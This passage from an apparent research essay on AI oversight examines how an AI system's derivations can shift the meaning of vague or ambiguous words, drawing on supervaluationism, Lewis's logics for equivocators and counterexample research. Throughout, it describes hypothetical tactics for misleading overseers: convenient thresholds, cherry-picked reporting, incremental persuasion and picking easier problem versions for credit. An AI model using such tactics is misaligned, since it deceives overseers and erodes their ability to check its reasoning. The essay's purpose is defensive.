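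The answers can differ because "density" occurs both in what the question assumes and in what it asks for, so reading it as natural density requires more of A + A and also more of the two parts. In the agent's counterexample, A + A has positive natural density, so it also has positive upper density. The upper-density result then lets us split A so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive upper density. Since A is a counterexample, at least one of these sets lacks positive natural density. The proportion of integers up to n that lie in that set must have no limit as n grows, because any limit would equal the set's upper density, which is positive. A mathematician who wanted to know whether both parts can be large might not regard the missing limit as a real obstacle.

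It isn't obvious which version Erdős had in mind, and his earlier papers don't agree on a definition. Erdős (1942), in *On the Asymptotic Density of the Sum of Two Sequences*, used Lev Schnirelmann's definition, the greatest lower bound of S(n)/n. A few years later Erdős and Niven, in *The α+β Hypothesis and Related Problems*, defined asymptotic density as the lower limit and called this a natural definition. That is the version still open, but a paper from the 1940s is weak evidence of what Erdős meant in 1994. Other Erdős questions have the same gap. The journal's editors, introducing Host (2019), *A short proof of a conjecture of Erdős*, remark that one first has to decide what "dense" means. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) calls informal statements "underspecified" when they are accurate but lack detail.

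"Density" here is closer to ambiguous than to vague, since each candidate meaning is complete, but we can still apply Fine's rule. If natural and upper density are both admissible, the answer "yes" is neither true nor false. The website marks the problem as solved, and a later derivation that cited "the solution to problem 741" for lower density would rely on an unproved claim. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741* helps prevent this by giving a separate statement for each meaning. Readers still need some care, because the page has "True" beside the lower-density statement without recording a proof.

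If the person who posed a problem is available, the obvious remedy is to ask what they meant. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green for functions with real values, but Green told them he had meant complex values. Numerical work then suggested a counterexample, and the agent proved that it settles the version he intended. Erdős died in 1996, so someone else has to decide what his ambiguous problems mean. When Adamczewski and Bloom found an ambiguous problem while selecting problems for a test of AI systems, Bloom chose the version that he thought best captured its "spirit", usually the hardest. This is a sensible precaution, because an AI system that earns credit for solved problems has an incentive to choose the easiest version.

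### Testing a choice of meaning

Several tests might separate legitimate sharpening from a change of meaning, but each of them fails somewhere when we use it alone.

The new meaning should at least keep the clear cases. This rules out a threshold of one half for "rare", but it still allows thresholds chosen for convenience. An AI system could set the threshold at exactly 1 in 3,000, so that fainting just qualifies, without reclassifying any clear case. The requirement also rules out replacing a meaning of "fish" that includes whales with the zoologists' concept. This is right for an overseer's purposes, however good the zoologists' concept is, because a premise that someone accepted about fish including whales may be false of fish without them.

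We can also require the new meaning to preserve links with other words and among borderline cases. But people insist on some links that no exact meaning can preserve. The pharmacist would probably agree that if a side effect with a rate of 1 in n is rare, so is one with a rate of 1 in n − 1, since the difference between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 4,999 seems too small to matter. But if we start from 1 in 10,000 and apply this principle 9,800 times, we conclude that the rash, with a rate of 1 in 200, is rare. This is a version of the sorites paradox, which is usually about heaps or baldness. Fine says that such a principle is false, because every precisification has some point at which it fails. He suspects that it seems true partly because that point shifts from one precisification to another. He may be right, but then somebody has to decide which of our firm convictions about a word to give up,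 and the AI system shouldn't do so alone.

Using one meaning throughout would have stopped the fainting argument, but it wouldn't stop an AI system that uses the same bad threshold everywhere. It can also be too strict. Doctors may reasonably use one standard for rare diseases and another for rare side effects. A derivation that mentions both needn't give them a common threshold as long as it doesn't treat them as the same, which is easy if each has its own word.

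If the AI system announces its choice, the overseer has a premise to check, but that premise may be false, just as the announced definition of "deleted" was false in the officer's sense. The AI system might also try forty thresholds and announce only the one that gives the conclusion it was asked to support, so it should report which other thresholds would change the conclusion. Better still, the pharmacist could choose a threshold before anyone looks at the measured rates.

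The most reliable of these tests is whether the conclusion holds on every admissible way of making the premise precise. But it doesn't help with decisions that need a cut-off. The hospital has to either order blood tests for fainting or not, even when the answer depends on what "rare" means. The pharmacist can still set a threshold, as long as everyone treats it as a new decision and not as what the old premise already meant.

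The test also depends on the range of choices, and "admissible" is itself vague. It is unclear, for example, whether a threshold of 1 in 900 or 1 in 12,000 is admissible. Fine leaves the notion undefined in his formal account, and Nolan notes that supervaluationists don't completely agree about what makes a precisification admissible. An online *primer on vagueness* reports general agreement that supervaluationism moves the problem up a level. Any line we draw around the borderline cases will have borderline cases of its own, and Fine finds no level at which it seems natural to stop.

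This gives an AI system room to manipulate the result. If it considers only thresholds from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000, fainting is rare on all of them. If it allows thresholds as loose as 1 in 100, even the rash is rare on some. The pharmacist should therefore set the range, and the AI system should say how far the range would have to extend before each conclusion changed. Seizures stay rare unless the threshold is stricter than 1 in 20,000, which is half the strictest one the pharmacist allowed. The rash becomes rare only with a threshold five times looser than the loosest. The pharmacist should also know that a side effect affecting 1 patient in 950 is not rare on any threshold in the range, but only narrowly misses the loosest one.

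Finally, we could ask whether the overseer endorses the choice on reflection. This seems to be what we care about, but an AI system could win the endorsement by persuasion. It might get the pharmacist to agree that 1 in 5,000 is rare, then 1 in 4,900, then 1 in 4,800, and so on until the rash counts as rare too. The pharmacist would have considered and approved every step. This is a plausible worry, since Wen and colleagues found that training a model for approval can make people accept more of its wrong answers. One safeguard is to also run the questions in the other direction, starting from a rate that clearly isn't rare. If the pharmacist's threshold depends on where the questions start, the endorsement reflects the questions more than what the pharmacist means by "rare."

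### Extending a concept as people would

Often the overseer has no time to reflect on every borderline case, or can't understand the case well enough to judge it, so an AI system has to predict what the overseer would say. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, calls this ability "human-like philosophy" and thinks it is important for AI alignment. Philosophers figure out how to apply a concept that works in familiar cases to strange ones. They adjust their general principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. AI systems will have to do the same in situations that their training didn't cover.

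Carlsmith says "human-like" rather than "correct" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept. His example is whether our existing moral practices permit medical experiments on pigs. Different ways of refining those practices might give different answers, and we may want the answer our own way of thinking would lead to, even if we can't describe that way of thinking. If so, teaching an AI system to extend our concepts is more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

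He expects very capable systems to be able to predict how people would extend their concepts. He worries mainly about whether the systems will extend the concepts that way themselves. Likewise, in a derivation, an AI system might correctly predict that the pharmacist would, after some thought, refuse to call fainting rare, and still use a threshold that counts it as rare.

Carlsmith doesn't think an AI system's concepts must match ours exactly. A system guided by a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", could still behave honestly in the cases that count. He also points out that borderline cases often matter less than clear ones, and that a well-behaved system can ask us when it is unsure. How much borderline cases matter depends on the concept. If we value life, it may not matter much whether a computer simulation that copies itself is alive. But fainting is a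 borderline case of "rare", and the hospital still needs to know whether patients are likely to faint.

Carlsmith also points out that people would extend the same concept in different ways, so someone has to decide whose reflection counts. A pharmacist and a patient who has fainted might never agree on what counts as "rare". He compares this to the familiar question of whom an AI system should be aligned with, and doesn't try to settle it. He raises a further difficulty, which is that philosophy, and especially ethics, offers little feedback. A forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, but everyone could come to agree about pigs and still be wrong.

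Carlsmith worries most about the concept of manipulation. Advanced AI systems may be able to influence people in ways that nobody has considered, and they will need to judge which of these count as manipulation. This threatens the idea of relying on what people would endorse on reflection, because reflection is a good guide only if nobody has manipulated it. An AI system that misjudged what counts as manipulation could lead us to endorse its mistake. He thinks that many other hard philosophical questions can wait until better AI systems can help with them, but that this one probably can't, because we will be talking to those systems while we work on the rest.

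Reflection can change how people apply a word even in cases they used to find clear, as when someone who has always eaten meat decides that eating meat is wrong. If the pharmacist would eventually adopt a stricter standard for "rare", an AI system that reuses a premise accepted under the old standard may need the pharmacist to accept it again under the new one. If the system predicts such a change, it should state that prediction as a separate premise, so that the pharmacist can reflect on the standard before relying on the conclusion.

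## Logics that stay safe when words are ambiguous

Most of the checks so far need somebody to suspect a particular word, such as "deleted" or "rare", and write out what it might mean. Logicians usually give similar advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we have to detect ambiguities if we want to tell valid arguments from invalid ones by their form. But an overseer may not know which word is ambiguous. Another approach is to weaken the logic so that it allows only steps that are safe even if a word changes its meaning halfway through. David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), describes two such logics and asks who would need them.

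### Three values

Lewis was responding to relevant logicians, who reject some inferences that classical logic allows, including the inference from a contradiction to any conclusion. Some of them defended this by arguing that a sentence and its negation can both be true. Graham Priest and Richard Routley thought this might really happen, for example with the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). Lewis insisted that nothing could be both true and false, though he admitted he couldn't defend this against people who questioned so much. But he thought ambiguous sentences come close to being both.

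Strictly speaking, an ambiguous sentence isn't true or false until we choose a reading. We can still ask whether it is true on some reading and whether it is false on some reading. If each reading makes the sentence either true or false, there are three possibilities:

- **T:** the sentence is true on every reading.
- **F:** the sentence is false on every reading.
- **B:** the sentence is true on some readings and false on others.

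These readings don't have to give a word the same meaning each time it appears. Lewis's example is "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank", where the natural reading gives "bank" two meanings.

Lewis's rules for "not", "and" and "or" can be stated by ranking the values F, B, T from lowest to highest. "A and C" has the lower of the values of A and C, and "A or C" has the higher. "Not" swaps T and F and leaves B unchanged. So if A has the value B, "A or not A" does too, because it is false when we read the first A as false and the second as true. Kit Fine's account of vagueness instead makes "fainting is rare or it isn't" simply true, because it gives "rare" the same threshold both times.

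Lewis considers two standards for a valid step. The first requires that if every premise is true on some reading, the conclusion is also true on some reading, so premises with the values T or B never lead to a conclusion with the value F. This gives the "first-degree" part of Priest's "logic of paradox" (LP), which covers steps between sentences that are not themselves about implication. The stricter standard adds that if every premise is true on all readings, so is the conclusion. The conclusion then never ranks below the lowest premise, which gives the first-degree part of R-mingle.

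### The deleted records again

Suppose a three-year-old record has left the index, but a copy is still on a tape in an unlocked storeroom. For this record, "Deleted records cannot leak" amounts to "The record is not deleted, or it cannot leak". The AI system's argument is then:

- The record is not deleted, or it cannot leak.
- The record is deleted.
- Therefore, the record cannot leak.

| Sentence | Value | Reason |
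|---|---|---|
| The record is deleted | B | It has left the index but is recoverable |
| The record is not deleted | B | "Not" leaves B as it is |
| The record cannot leak | F | A thief could take the tape |
| The record is not deleted, or it cannot leak | B | B is the higher of B and F |

Both premises have the value B and the conclusion has the value F, so the step is invalid in LP and in R-mingle. It infers C from "not A, or C" and A, a form called disjunctive syllogism. This form is valid in classical logic because accepting A rules out "not A" and leaves only C, but accepting A doesn't rule out "not A" when A has the value B.

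The data protection officer can reject the step from its form alone, without knowing that "deleted" or any other word is ambiguous, so a simple program could do the checking. The program would also reject the derivation in which the AI system added its own definition of "deleted", because that derivation still has to get from "deleted" to "cannot leak".

### What survives

We can test other familiar rules by trying the three values in each:

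| Rule | Valid in LP | Valid in R-mingle |
|---|---|---|
| From A and C separately, infer "A and C" | Yes | Yes |
| From "A and C", infer A | Yes | Yes |
| From A, infer "A or C" | Yes | Yes |
| From "not (A and C)", infer "not A, or not C" | Yes | Yes |
| From "A or C", infer anything that follows from A and also from C | Yes | Yes |
| From any A, infer "C or not C" | Yes | No |
| If C follows from A, then "not A" follows from "not C" | No | Yes |
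| From "not A, or C" and A, infer C | No | No |
| From "not A, or C" and "not C", infer "not A" | No | No |
| From "not A, or C" and "not C, or E", infer "not A, or E" | No | No |
| From "A and not A", infer any C | No | No |

The losses are serious. Logicians often treat "if A, then C" as "not A, or C". On that treatment, we can no longer use modus ponens, which infers C from A and "if A, then C" and is probably the most common step in any derivation. We can't chain conditionals either. Suppose A is "the record is older than a year", C is "the record is deleted" and E is "the record cannot leak". "If A, then C" and "if C, then E" both have the value B, but "if A, then E" has the value F. Proof by contradiction also fails. A contradiction can be true on a mixed reading, so deriving one from an assumption doesn't refute the assumption.

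### Ways to keep classical logic

Lewis compares these logics with less drastic options. Classical logic preserves truth on every uniform reading of a whole argument, which is the same guarantee that formal steps have. The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski proposed a standard between classical logic and LP. As Lewis explains it, each sentence must have a uniform reading, but different sentences may have different ones. A step is valid if the conclusion is true on some uniform reading whenever each premise is true on some uniform reading.

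Jaśkowski's standard also rejects the argument about the record, because the premises can be true on different readings. But it accepts the same argument if the AI system combines the premises into one sentence, "The record is not deleted or cannot leak, and it is deleted". No uniform reading makes this sentence true, so it doesn't count as a true premise under this standard. LP still rejects the argument, since the combined sentence has the value B.

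Lewis imagines a pessimist who finds both standards useless. The pessimist thinks that ambiguity, in a broad sense that includes vagueness, is everywhere, and that we have no unambiguous language in which to clear it up. They can accept a premise only as true on some reading, or at best on all of them. To apply the classical guarantee, they would need to know that a single uniform reading makes all the premises true. To apply Jaśkowski's, they would need to know that each premise is true on some uniform reading, not only on a mixed one. Knowing either would require separating the meanings, which the pessimist thinks we can't do. LP and R-mingle require less knowledge because they permit mixed readings.

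Lewis also had an idea about inconsistent beliefs. He once thought that a local street, Nassau Street, went more or less from east to west, that the railroad near it went more or less from north to south, and that the two were more or less parallel. He allowed an error of only 20 degrees in each case, so the three beliefs couldn't all be true. But he never believed all three at once, so he never drew absurd conclusions from them. His beliefs were in overlapping fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. When he finally put the fragments together, he realised that both the street and the railroad ran roughly northeast-southwest.

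On this view, people avoid trouble by not combining premises from fragments that disagree. Even inferring the conjunction "A and C" from the separate premises A and C is unsafe if they come from different fragments, although LP and R-mingle both allow it. The officer's situation looks similar. When reading policy, the officer might accept that deleted records cannot leak; when reading the log, that this record is deleted; and when standing in the storeroom, that this record can leak. These sentences look inconsistent, although the beliefs behind them are all true.

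Keeping the policy and the log apart would prevent the bad inference, but the officer wanted a derivation to combine what the lawyers know with what the engineers know. A more practical rule would be to label each premise with its source and check the shared words whenever a step combines premises from different sources.

### Would it help an overseer?

Holding an AI system to LP would make equivocation much harder, but it would also block a lot of good reasoning. For example, the system couldn't argue that the only copy is on tape 1 or tape 2, that it isn't on tape 1, and that it is therefore on tape 2. This argument contains no ambiguity, but it has the same form as the bad one. The system also couldn't use the officer's repaired derivation about records that left the index more than ninety days ago. That derivation states its bridge premise and reaches a true conclusion, but it depends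 on a chain of conditionals. If LP rejects the repaired derivation along with the faulty one, the AI system has little reason to write bridge premises.

We can recover something useful from the rejected steps. By Lewis's rules, the premises about the record do imply a weaker conclusion, which is valid in LP and in R-mingle:

- The record cannot leak, or it is both deleted and not deleted.

In classical logic we would ignore the second half as impossible. If "deleted" may be ambiguous, the second half is a warning that the argument works only if "The record is deleted" isn't true in one sense and false in another. A checking program could produce such a warning for each disjunctive syllogism, and the overseer could then check the sentence involved. This would be much less work than examining every word, although a long derivation might still produce hundreds of warnings.

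Lewis's own answer to the pessimist is similar. He agrees that we may never remove all ambiguity, but says we only need to make our words precise enough that every sentence in the reasoning is true on all its remaining readings or false on all of them. Then no sentence has the value B, and the rules for T and F are the classical ones. If the contractor has destroyed every copy of a record, "The record is deleted" is true whether "deleted" means out of the index or unrecoverable. The officer can use classical logic without deciding which it means.

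Lewis was unsure whether we can always do this, and suspected that perplexing subjects might be an exception. It still seems the right thing for an overseer to try first. In a disjunctive syllogism, only the sentence that drops out has to be settled. If A has the value T, "not A" has the value F, so "not A, or C" can be true on some reading only if C is true on some reading.

A step that is valid in LP can still mislead an overseer, because LP guarantees only that the conclusion is true on some reading, which may not be the overseer's. For example, "The record is deleted" rightly follows from itself in LP. But the officer who read this in the log and then told a customer that the company no longer held her data made no logical mistake detectable in LP.

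### Later logics of ambiguity

A much stricter standard would catch the officer's mistake. In *Sequent systems for nondeterministic propositional logics without reflexivity*, Louwe Kuijer requires every reading of the premises to imply every reading of the conclusion. "The record is deleted" then doesn't follow from itself, because a record can be out of the index and still be recoverable. This standard is safe, but an AI system that couldn't repeat a premise would have trouble writing any derivation.

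Uwe Reyle, in *On Reasoning with Ambiguities* (1995), tested several such standards against arguments that people find obviously good or bad. If one true reading of a premise is enough to support one reading of the conclusion, "There is a big plant in front of my house" implies that there is a big building there. We might instead require every reading of the premises to support the conclusion, choosing the readings of each sentence separately. But then we lose this argument:

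- If the students get £10, they buy books.
- The students get £10.
- Therefore, they buy books.

"The students get £10" could mean £10 each or £10 between them, but an argument that uses the sentence twice can still seem fine because we naturally read it the same way both times. Reyle therefore marks sentences whose readings have to match, and considers only the combinations where they match.

Reyle's marks describe how one person understands their own premises. If someone else asks whether a conclusion follows, they may have a different reading in mind, and Reyle leaves that problem to a theory of dialogue. The same problem arises when an AI system reasons from an overseer's premises. The system can mark two uses of "deleted" as having the same meaning, but that is a claim for the overseer to check.

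Massimo Poesio, in *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity*, doubts that we should define what follows from an ambiguous sentence. He thinks people have no clear intuitions about this, because they first settle on a reading and then decide what follows from it. His theory describes how they might settle on one. "Kermit croaked" can mean that Kermit made a frog's noise or that he died. Under one rule, a listener assumes the noise if Kermit is a frog, unless something rules it out. Under another, the listener assumes death if Kermit is like a human. Kermit is both, so the rules give two results and the listener notices the ambiguity.

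Under rules like these, "deleted" might mean "unrecoverable" in a policy and "removed from the index" in a log. Using a different word for each meaning would then expose the gap in the AI system's argument. But each rule is only a reasonable guess, and a wrong guess could hide an ambiguity as easily as reveal one.

Guido Vanackere and others have developed "adaptive" logics, which assume each word has one meaning until the premises give a reason to think otherwise. This restores most ordinary reasoning. But when the premises are consistent, an adaptive logic has exactly the same consequences as classical logic. The two premises about the record are consistent, so the officer would still get the false conclusion. The logic would help only if the officer had also accepted that the record can leak, and an officer who accepted that would hardly need the logic.

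### Trust and distrust

Wurm (2025), in *The Family of Ambiguity Logics*, argues that no single logic of ambiguity is right for every purpose. Some of the logics he studies assume trust, meaning that people use each ambiguous word in one sense throughout an argument. Others assume distrust. In his example, Peter loves plants, and anyone who loves plants loves nature, so Peter loves nature. This argument is good under trust but not under distrust, because "plants" in the first premise might mean factories.

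Relying on trust means we can't always combine the results of separate arguments. Wurm might tell his children one day that ice is frozen water and another day that water is liquid, and be trustworthy both times, but he would never say that ice is liquid. This would be a problem for an AI system that builds a long derivation from earlier results, even if each earlier result used its words consistently.

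Wurm proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In ordinary logic, a valid form stays valid whatever sentences we put into it, and we can replace any sentence with an equivalent one without affecting validity. A logic that represents ambiguity and has some basic properties can't keep both principles without becoming trivial. If it kept both, a sentence with three meanings would be equivalent to one without the middle meaning. In logics of trust, replacing a sentence with an equivalent one can therefore make a valid argument invalid, while in logics of distrust a valid form can fail for some sentences.

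One of the distrustful logics comes from *Ambiguity and reasoning* (van Eijck and Jaspars, 1996). According to Wurm, it preserves both truth on every reading and truth on some reading, as Lewis's stricter standard does. Wurm suggests that distrust suits statements from independent sources, or reasoning with the devil. The officer's premises come from lawyers and a log, so distrust seems appropriate even if the AI system is honest.

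Wurm leaves applications aside, and Lewis was writing about human reasoning, so applying their logics to AI output takes some inference. The nearest uses in computing concern a machine's input. Poesio's theory is the basis of a program that interprets what people say in conversation, and Lewis mentions work by Nuel Belnap on how a question-answering computer should handle contradictory data.

The closest formal match to an overseer and an AI system comes from economics. Halpern and Kets (2014), in *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity*, give each person a single reading of every sentence, but different people can have different readings without realising it. In one version of their logic, it never occurs to person i that person j might read a sentence φ differently. According to i, j believes φ exactly when

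P_j([φ]_i) = 1,

where [φ]_i is the set of situations in which φ is true as i reads it, and P_j gives j's probabilities. So i uses j's evidence but i's own meaning.

Suppose the officer is certain that a record has been removed from the index but suspects that a copy remains on tape. An AI system that takes "deleted" to mean "removed from the index" would conclude that the officer believes the record is deleted. The officer, who takes the word to mean "unrecoverable", would deny this. The system could therefore, in good faith, cite a sentence as an accepted premise when the officer had never accepted it.

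Halpern and Kets also show that we can avoid models with different readings by extending the language to describe how each person interprets a sentence. In the officer's case, the AI system would have to write "deleted in the log's sense" or "deleted in the officer's sense". Only the first describes something the officer believes about the record.

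## Asking the overseer for a case where the premises hold and the conclusion fails

Labels such as "deleted in the log's sense" help only once somebody has noticed that the log and the officer use the word differently. But an overseer can discover that a derivation fails without noticing the difference. In what we'll call countermodel elicitation, we ask the overseer for a possible situation in which every accepted premise is true and the conclusion is false, or we describe a situation and ask whether it meets this description. The overseer answers using the words as they normally understand them.

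One such situation is enough, because to say that a conclusion follows from some premises is to say something about every possible situation. Let [P] be the set of situations in which the overseer would call the sentence P true. If a conclusion C follows from the premises P₁ to Pₙ as the overseer understands them, then

[P₁] ∩ … ∩ [Pₙ] ⊆ [C].

If the derivation is valid, its conclusion is true in every situation where all the premises are true, as the overseer understands them. A single situation where the premises are all true and the conclusion is false therefore refutes it. This test doesn't require anyone to find the word whose meaning shifted, or even to know that one did. It also works if the overseer reads a word differently in different premises, because whether a premise is true in a situation depends only on how they understand that one sentence. Padoa's method requires more, because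 it starts from a particular word and compares two models.

### The deleted records, step by step

Somebody first writes down the accepted premises and the conclusion. Nobody may change them after that, so that the AI system can't respond to a countermodel by quietly adjusting a premise. The data protection officer doesn't see the derivation yet.

Next, somebody thinks of situations. It's best to describe them without the words that do the work in the premises. A description should therefore say where the copies of a record are and who can reach them, without calling the record "deleted". Suppose the company has only one record older than a year. The officer then judges each sentence separately in each situation:

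| Situation of the old record | "Deleted records cannot leak" | "Every record older than a year has been deleted" | "No record older than a year can leak" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in the index | True | False | False |
| Out of the index, and nobody has a copy | True | True | True |
| Out of the index, with a copy on a tape in a vault no thief could open | True | True | True |
| Out of the index, with a copy on a tape in an unlocked storeroom | True | True | False |

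The last situation is a countermodel. The officer should give these verdicts before reading the derivation, because a fluent argument might lead them to infer the conclusion from the premises ("it's deleted, so it must be safe") and forget the tape.

The officer might instead call the second premise false in the last situation, because after reading about the tape they take "deleted" to mean unrecoverable in that premise too. Then the situation isn't a countermodel, but it is still useful. The officer accepted the premise because of the log, which would look the same whether or not the tape existed. So we should also ask whether the officer's evidence rules this situation out. If it doesn't, the officer has no good reason to accept the premise in that sense.

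Finally, the officer reads the derivation and judges each line in the storeroom situation, stopping at the first false one, which must exist because the conclusion is false. Every line before it is true, so the false line is either something the AI system added or something that doesn't follow from the earlier lines. Here, "The old record has been deleted" is true, according to the log, and the next line, "The old record cannot leak", is false. The AI system inferred the second line from the first using the premise about deleted records, so only this last step identifies "deleted" as the word whose meaning shifted.

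### How well people find counterexamples

People can use counterexamples without training in logic. *Development and necessary norms of reasoning* describes children of six or seven who are told that if an animal is a dog, it has four legs, and that a particular animal has four legs. They readily deny that it must be a dog, and point out that cats have four legs too. In *Strategies in syllogistic reasoning*, Bucciarelli and Johnson-Laird (1999) found that untrained adults could build counterexamples when asked to refute a conclusion.

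Adults also look for counterexamples without being asked. Neth and Johnson-Laird (1999), in *The Search for Counterexamples in Human Reasoning*, had 20 Princeton undergraduates think aloud about eight arguments. The premises of one were that more than half of a group of visitors speak English, more than half speak French and more than half speak German, and its conclusion was that somebody in the group speaks all three. Three visitors who each speak a different pair of these languages are a counterexample. Every student produced at least one counterexample, and 72% of all answers were correct. The students were right 62 of the 69 times they called an argument invalid, but only 53 of the 91 times they called one valid. An overseer's judgment that a derivation is invalid may therefore deserve much more trust than a judgment that it is valid.

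How reliably people reject an invalid conclusion also depends on whether it contradicts the premises or is consistent with them but doesn't follow. Given the premise "A or B, or both", for example, "neither A nor B" is a contradiction, while "A and B" is consistent but doesn't follow. Johnson-Laird and Hasson (2003) compared the two kinds. According to Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Mental models and human reasoning*, people correctly rejected 92% of the contradictory conclusions but only 74% of the consistent ones. They used counterexamples for 51% of the consistent conclusions and 21% of the contradictory ones, where they could simply point out the contradiction. The conclusion about old records is the harder kind, since it's consistent with the premises and might even be true.

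People also search less for counterexamples when they like the conclusion. Johnson-Laird describes an experiment in which people read that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant are gourmets and that some of the gourmets are wine-drinkers. Most concluded that some of the Frenchmen are wine-drinkers, which doesn't follow. When the second premise was that some of the gourmets are Italians, very few concluded that some of the Frenchmen are Italians. The two arguments have the same form, but the absurd conclusion made people look for another possibility. The officer probably hopes and expects that the old records are safe, and so may not look hard for a case in which they aren't.

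One remedy might be to have the officer assume the conclusion is false. We could say, "An old record has leaked, although both premises are true. What happened?" People are good at inventing explanations. Johnson-Laird reports a study that paired sentences from unrelated stories, such as one saying that Celia went to a shop that sold TVs and another that she had just had her ears pierced. Most of the time people could explain the combination. One suggested that she was getting reception in her earrings. An officer asked to explain a leak might think of a backup sooner than one asked whether an argument is valid, although the study didn't test that.

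Experiments with geometry give some support for searching for counterexamples by working from the conclusion. Hamami, Mumma and Amalric (2021), in *Counterexample search in diagram-based geometric reasoning*, asked 24 adults who hadn't studied mathematics at university to draw a situation, such as a line through a point outside a circle. They then said whether something true in their drawing, such as the line crossing the circle, had to be true in every such situation. If they said no, they made a second drawing to show why. Participants who had drawn the premises correctly gave the right answer for 96.0% of valid arguments and 80.1% of invalid ones, and 96.6% of the correct rejections came with a correct counterexample. Between the two drawings, participants changed the objects mentioned in the conclusion about twice as often as other objects.

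In a later experiment, Hamami and colleagues supplied the diagram and allowed ten seconds for each answer. People recognised 73.5% of the invalid arguments when a small change to the diagram would give a counterexample, and 64.4% when it took a large change. By analogy, an officer who pictures an old record as a shredded disk would have to change that picture a lot to arrive at the storeroom tape. Starting from several quite different situations would help.

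It would also help to write the situations down and consider them one at a time. Johnson-Laird says that keeping more than three possibilities in mind causes trouble, and Santamaria, Byrne and Espino, in *Counterexample availability*, suggest that limited working memory may explain why people fail to look for counterexamples. People can go badly wrong even with short puzzles. In one that Johnson-Laird describes, only one of these statements about a hand of cards is true:

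- There is a king or an ace, or both.
- There is a queen or an ace, or both.
- There is a jack or a ten, or both.

When asked, 95% of people said the hand could contain an ace. But an ace would make the first two statements both true. Someone who took an ace and checked each statement against it would probably see this, and the officer's table of situations requires the same kind of checking.

### Situations from a second AI system

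An officer who has never heard of backup tapes won't think of one. A colleague from the IT department or a second AI system that knows about storage could help.

A hint from the helper may be enough. In Johnson-Laird's example, Al is a blood relative of Ben, and Ben is a blood relative of Cath. Many people conclude that Al is a blood relative of Cath. A reminder that people can be related by marriage helps them see that Al and Cath could be Ben's parents. For the officer, the hint might be that data can survive outside the live system. A hint lets the officer build the rest of the situation in their own terms.

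A complete description from an AI system can contain the same shift in meaning as the derivation. Suppose the second system writes, "The company deleted the record, and a thief then searched its servers and found nothing." Here "deleted" means removed from the index, but the officer takes it to mean destroyed and sees no problem. The description never mentions the tape. Descriptions should therefore avoid the premises' words, and the officer should insist on knowing where every copy is.

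A second system that earned credit for every derivation it defeated would create the opposite problem. Exceptions are easy to invent, and they can stop people from accepting good arguments. *Causal conditionals and counterfactuals* reports an experiment with about twenty people in each group, who reasoned from a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Participants drew the simplest valid inference, modus ponens, 86% of the time when they read the statement on its own, but only 49% of the time when it came in a story with counterexamples.

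People also come up with such exceptions themselves. In *Reasoning beyond clicks*, Knauff and Gazzo Castañeda (2025) let 20 people answer reasoning problems in their own words, as they would in everyday life. About 42% of the answers mentioned a concrete exception, and exceptions were no rarer for valid inferences than for invalid ones. The paper's introductory example uses the rule that if the traffic light is red, the car stops. Told that the light is red and asked whether the car stops, someone might reply that it won't if the driver is escaping from the police.

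The escaping driver is a counterexample to the rule but not to the inference, because the premise is false in that situation. The officer's table would show this, since it has a column for every premise. The answer is still useful because it shows that the person doesn't quite believe the rule as written. An overseer who keeps marking an "accepted" premise false should take it off the list or add the exceptions to it.

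### Situations from a program

A model finder is a program that takes sentences in a formal language and tries to construct a situation in which they are true. If we give it the premises and the negation of the conclusion, anything it constructs is a countermodel.

Evee, a set of add-ons for the ontology editor Protégé, constructs cases where the premises hold and the conclusion fails. The premises here are an ontology, meaning a formal vocabulary with rules. Suppose a user expects an ontology to imply that every C is a D, and it doesn't. *Why Not?* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2023) describes one version of the tool that starts with a single C and adds whatever the rules require. If every C must have some B as a part, for example, the tool gives this C a B. To keep the picture small, it reuses things it has already introduced, unless doing so would turn the original C into a D. The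 user sees the result as a diagram of circles and arrows.

The example is an unfinished ontology of pizzas, which doesn't imply that spicy American pizzas are spicy pizzas. The diagram shows a spicy American pizza that isn't a spicy pizza. It also shows a topping that is both mozzarella and tomato, because the ontology has no rule that cheese toppings aren't vegetable toppings. The user can add this rule and ask for a new diagram.

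Unfortunately, a model finder would find nothing wrong with the deleted-records argument as it stands. The program uses one symbol for "deleted" in both premises, and on any single reading of that symbol the argument is valid. To expose the fault, we have to give each occurrence its own symbol:

- Deleted₁ records cannot leak.
- Every record older than a year has been deleted₂.
- Therefore, no record older than a year can leak.

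A program will now easily find a countermodel in which an old record can leak because it is deleted₂ but not deleted₁. The program can't determine whether such a record is possible, so the officer has to decide that, with help from someone who knows what each premise is based on.

If we split every repeated word like this, even those we don't suspect, then even excellent arguments would have countermodels, including silly ones in which "record" means a customer's file in one premise and a vinyl disc in the next. Each time the officer dismissed a countermodel, they would in effect be accepting a bridge premise, such as that whatever is deleted₂ is also deleted₁. As with new words, splitting is worth the trouble only for terms like "deleted".

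### Do the diagrams help?

In *Explaining Reasoning Results for OWL Ontologies with EVEE* (2024), Alrabbaa and colleagues interviewed 18 Protégé users while they repaired ontologies about pizzas, animals or university lectures. Each user worked without help, with counterexamples, and with abduction, which lists statements that would make the missing conclusion follow if added. Fifteen users preferred counterexamples to no help, and sixteen preferred abduction to no help. Between the two methods, ten preferred abduction and six preferred counterexamples. Fifteen made positive comments about the counterexample diagrams, but seventeen had complaints, including that the diagrams were sometimes too confusing.

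Abduction gives an overseer a list of possible bridge premises. Given the officer's premises with the two meanings separated, it might suggest the premise that whatever has left the index is unrecoverable. The users liked abduction largely because they could add a suggestion to the ontology without typing it in. That is convenient when you already know the conclusion should follow, as these users did, but an officer who doesn't know this could click on a false bridge premise and make a bad derivation valid. It would be safer to show a countermodel first and offer the bridge premise afterwards.

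A larger experiment didn't find that either method improved people's reasoning. Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *In the Heart of the Beholder*, randomly gave 63 students from a logic course counterexamples, abduction or no explanation. The students saw an example of a conclusion that didn't follow, then judged whether similar conclusions did. One type of mistake was to infer that a pizza is vegetarian from a list of vegetarian ingredients, without knowing that it has no others. The average scores out of 24 were:

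| Group | Students | Average score |
|---|---|---|
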